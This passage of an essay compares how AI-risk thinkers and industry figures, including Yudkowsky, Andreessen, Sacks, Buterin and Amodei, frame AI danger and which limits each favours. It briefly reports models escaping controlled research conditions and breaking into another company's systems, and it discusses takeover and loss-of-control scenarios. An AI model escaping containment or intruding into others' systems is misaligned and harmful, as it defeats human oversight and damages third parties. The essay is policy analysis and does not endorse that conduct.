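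For superintelligence, however, MIRI has reversed Max More's burden of proof, so builders would have to show that the machine was safe before anyone made it. More drew up his Proactionary Principle to prevent such rules. The conditions for lifting the ban might include expert agreement that alignment methods work and a research field with years of successes.

Because MIRI treats AI as an exception, the reversal is a weaker test than it first appears. Yudkowsky gave up his opposition to restricting AI, but he and his colleagues seem to have kept much of their general preference for leaving technology unrestricted. Someone who thinks this preference supports the goal-specification framing can reply that the preference never went away.

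The test also comes too late to show why Yudkowsky adopted the framing. He could have first described the danger as a design problem because he disliked political remedies, then kept that description out of habit, because he had spent his career on it, or because later evidence seemed to support it. MIRI also recruits people who already share the diagnosis, so it is not surprising that the institute kept it.

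Yudkowsky's reversal shows that someone can describe AI danger as a problem of goals and still recommend a treaty, inspections and, in the last resort, force. This counts against the idea that the framing depends on opposition to restriction. His diagnosis changed little between 2001, when he used it to explain why law was useless, and 2023, when he used it to explain why law was necessary. His estimate of how hard the problem was changed much more.

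### Optimists who still oppose limits

The investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) seven months after Yudkowsky's article. As 404 Media reported, he called impeding AI "a form of murder" and listed "existential risk" and the "Precautionary Principle" among the ideas he considered enemies. His reasoning resembles the argument about delayed drugs and has the same weakness if the technology might kill far more people than it saves.

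Andreessen had addressed that possibility in *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He wrote that AI "doesn't have goals" because it is not alive, and that the greatest risk was China winning the race to develop it. But an AI can have a goal in the sense that matters here without being alive, just as a thermostat can.

David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, gave a more detailed answer. In August 2025 he said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* that Sacks argued the pessimists had expected one AI to improve itself suddenly and leave every competitor behind, but that several companies had instead kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability. He thought this competition would prevent an "Orwellian" future in which one model or faction ruled.

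Sacks had identified the most important assumption in Yudkowsky's original argument, that there would be a single winner. Close competition is good evidence that a takeoff has not already begun. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a small lead could grow quickly once AIs do most of the work of improving AI. Competition also does nothing to prevent a disaster caused by companies racing one another.

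He also said that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. The Riemann machine did not set its own objective either. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was running under controlled research conditions escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks.

Sacks still opposed regulation after that. He told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports his view that developers should be responsible for safety. In August he had objected to what he called "a DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues for approval and an advantage for China (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, 2026). Sacks said that Dario Amodei, the head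 of the AI company Anthropic, thought the most advanced AI was too powerful to distribute, while he thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

So the danger Sacks sees lies in who controls the technology. Max More similarly fears a state strong enough to ban AI. Both men worry about political power, although the causal chain would lead us to expect people who distrust restriction, as they do, to overlook politics. But they worry more about governments and monopolies than about the harm that many competing companies might do together.

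Officials in the same administration restricted AI anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials examined what it could do. The officials based these restrictions on the models' abilities and did not need a theory of the models' goals.

### Between a halt and a free hand

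Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delay did harm, but he thought AI was different because it could become a new kind of mind, more intelligent than humans. He proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over others. His examples included vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software.

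This is selective support guided by a rule. Scher and colleagues object that defence may be too slow or too expensive, for example against a new biological weapon. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have time to exploit weak points before anyone repairs them.

Buterin seems to have shared some of that worry. In a second essay, in January 2025, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if a serious danger appeared. Large AI machines would need weekly approval from several international bodies, and the approval would cover all the machines or none, so that nobody could make an exception for an ally. If software kept improving at the rate MIRI's staff cite, it would make up for a 90 per cent cut in about two years, so the pause would give roughly the time he asked for and little more.

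Amodei (2026), who is closer to the centre of the industry, calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons are that authoritarian states might build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He hopes a careful company can lead by example and that rivals will copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. This is much like the Singularity Institute's plan in 2001.

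Unlike Yudkowsky in 2001, Amodei also wants a law. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, audits, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggests letting the government block dangerous training and making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. If a generation of models would otherwise take six months, a 90-day wait would stretch it to nine, slowing progress to two-thirds of its speed without setting an upper limit. Yudkowsky's 2001 improvements counter would also have given people time to inspect the AI before it improved itself further, but he left the inspection to the programmers.

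Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use rules to keep out small ones. If testing a model cost $10 million, a company with Anthropic's income could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to close. Amodei answered in August that many of the rules he had supported exempted small companies or applied only to the most advanced models. That meets much of the objection, but exempting small companies leaves a gap if one of them builds a dangerous model. Everyone in this argument also has interests to protect, since Amodei runs one of the large companies, and Andreessen and Sacks made their careers investing in young ones.

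In January 2026 Amodei criticised the older assumption that a powerful AI would pursue a single, narrow goal. He worries about loss of control, but also about criminals, dictatorships and companies in a hurry. Competition is even more prominent in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains their view that no company or country can slow down alone. They did not call for a pause, and they left open when anyone should use the tools to slow development.

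Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, moved further from the goal-specification framing in November. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each new step. They warned, VandeHei and Allen report, that even a "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control. Altman and Brockman treat losing control as a danger in itself, whatever the machine's goals, whereas *Creating Friendly AI* would have counted it as success, since Yudkowsky expected programmers to lose their influence over a Friendly AI as it grew.

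| Person or group | Main danger | Preferred limits |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and MIRI | The machine's goals | An international halt |
| Buterin | Uncontrolled AI and concentrated power | Defensive technology, with a pause in reserve |
| Amodei | Loss of control, misuse and authoritarian states | Mandatory tests and waits, but no general pause |
| Altman and Brockman | Loss of control, even over aligned AI | Shared limits on superintelligence |
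| Sacks | Centralised control | Opposes a licensing agency |
| Andreessen | Lost benefits and a Chinese victory | Opposes any slowing |

Among these people, opposition to limits goes with denying that a machine's own goals are a serious danger. The framing that Yudkowsky once combined with hostility to regulation now goes with the strictest proposal. The pattern could arise because people who see no danger have no reason to accept limits, or because people who dislike regulation find it easier to believe there is nothing to regulate. In the second case, distrust of restriction would still affect how people describe AI danger, by leading them to dismiss it instead of treating it as a design problem.

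Ben Goertzel is an exception. He opposes restrictions and thinks an AI's goals matter, but he thinks giving it good ones will probably not be very hard. Yudkowsky expected much the same in 2001.
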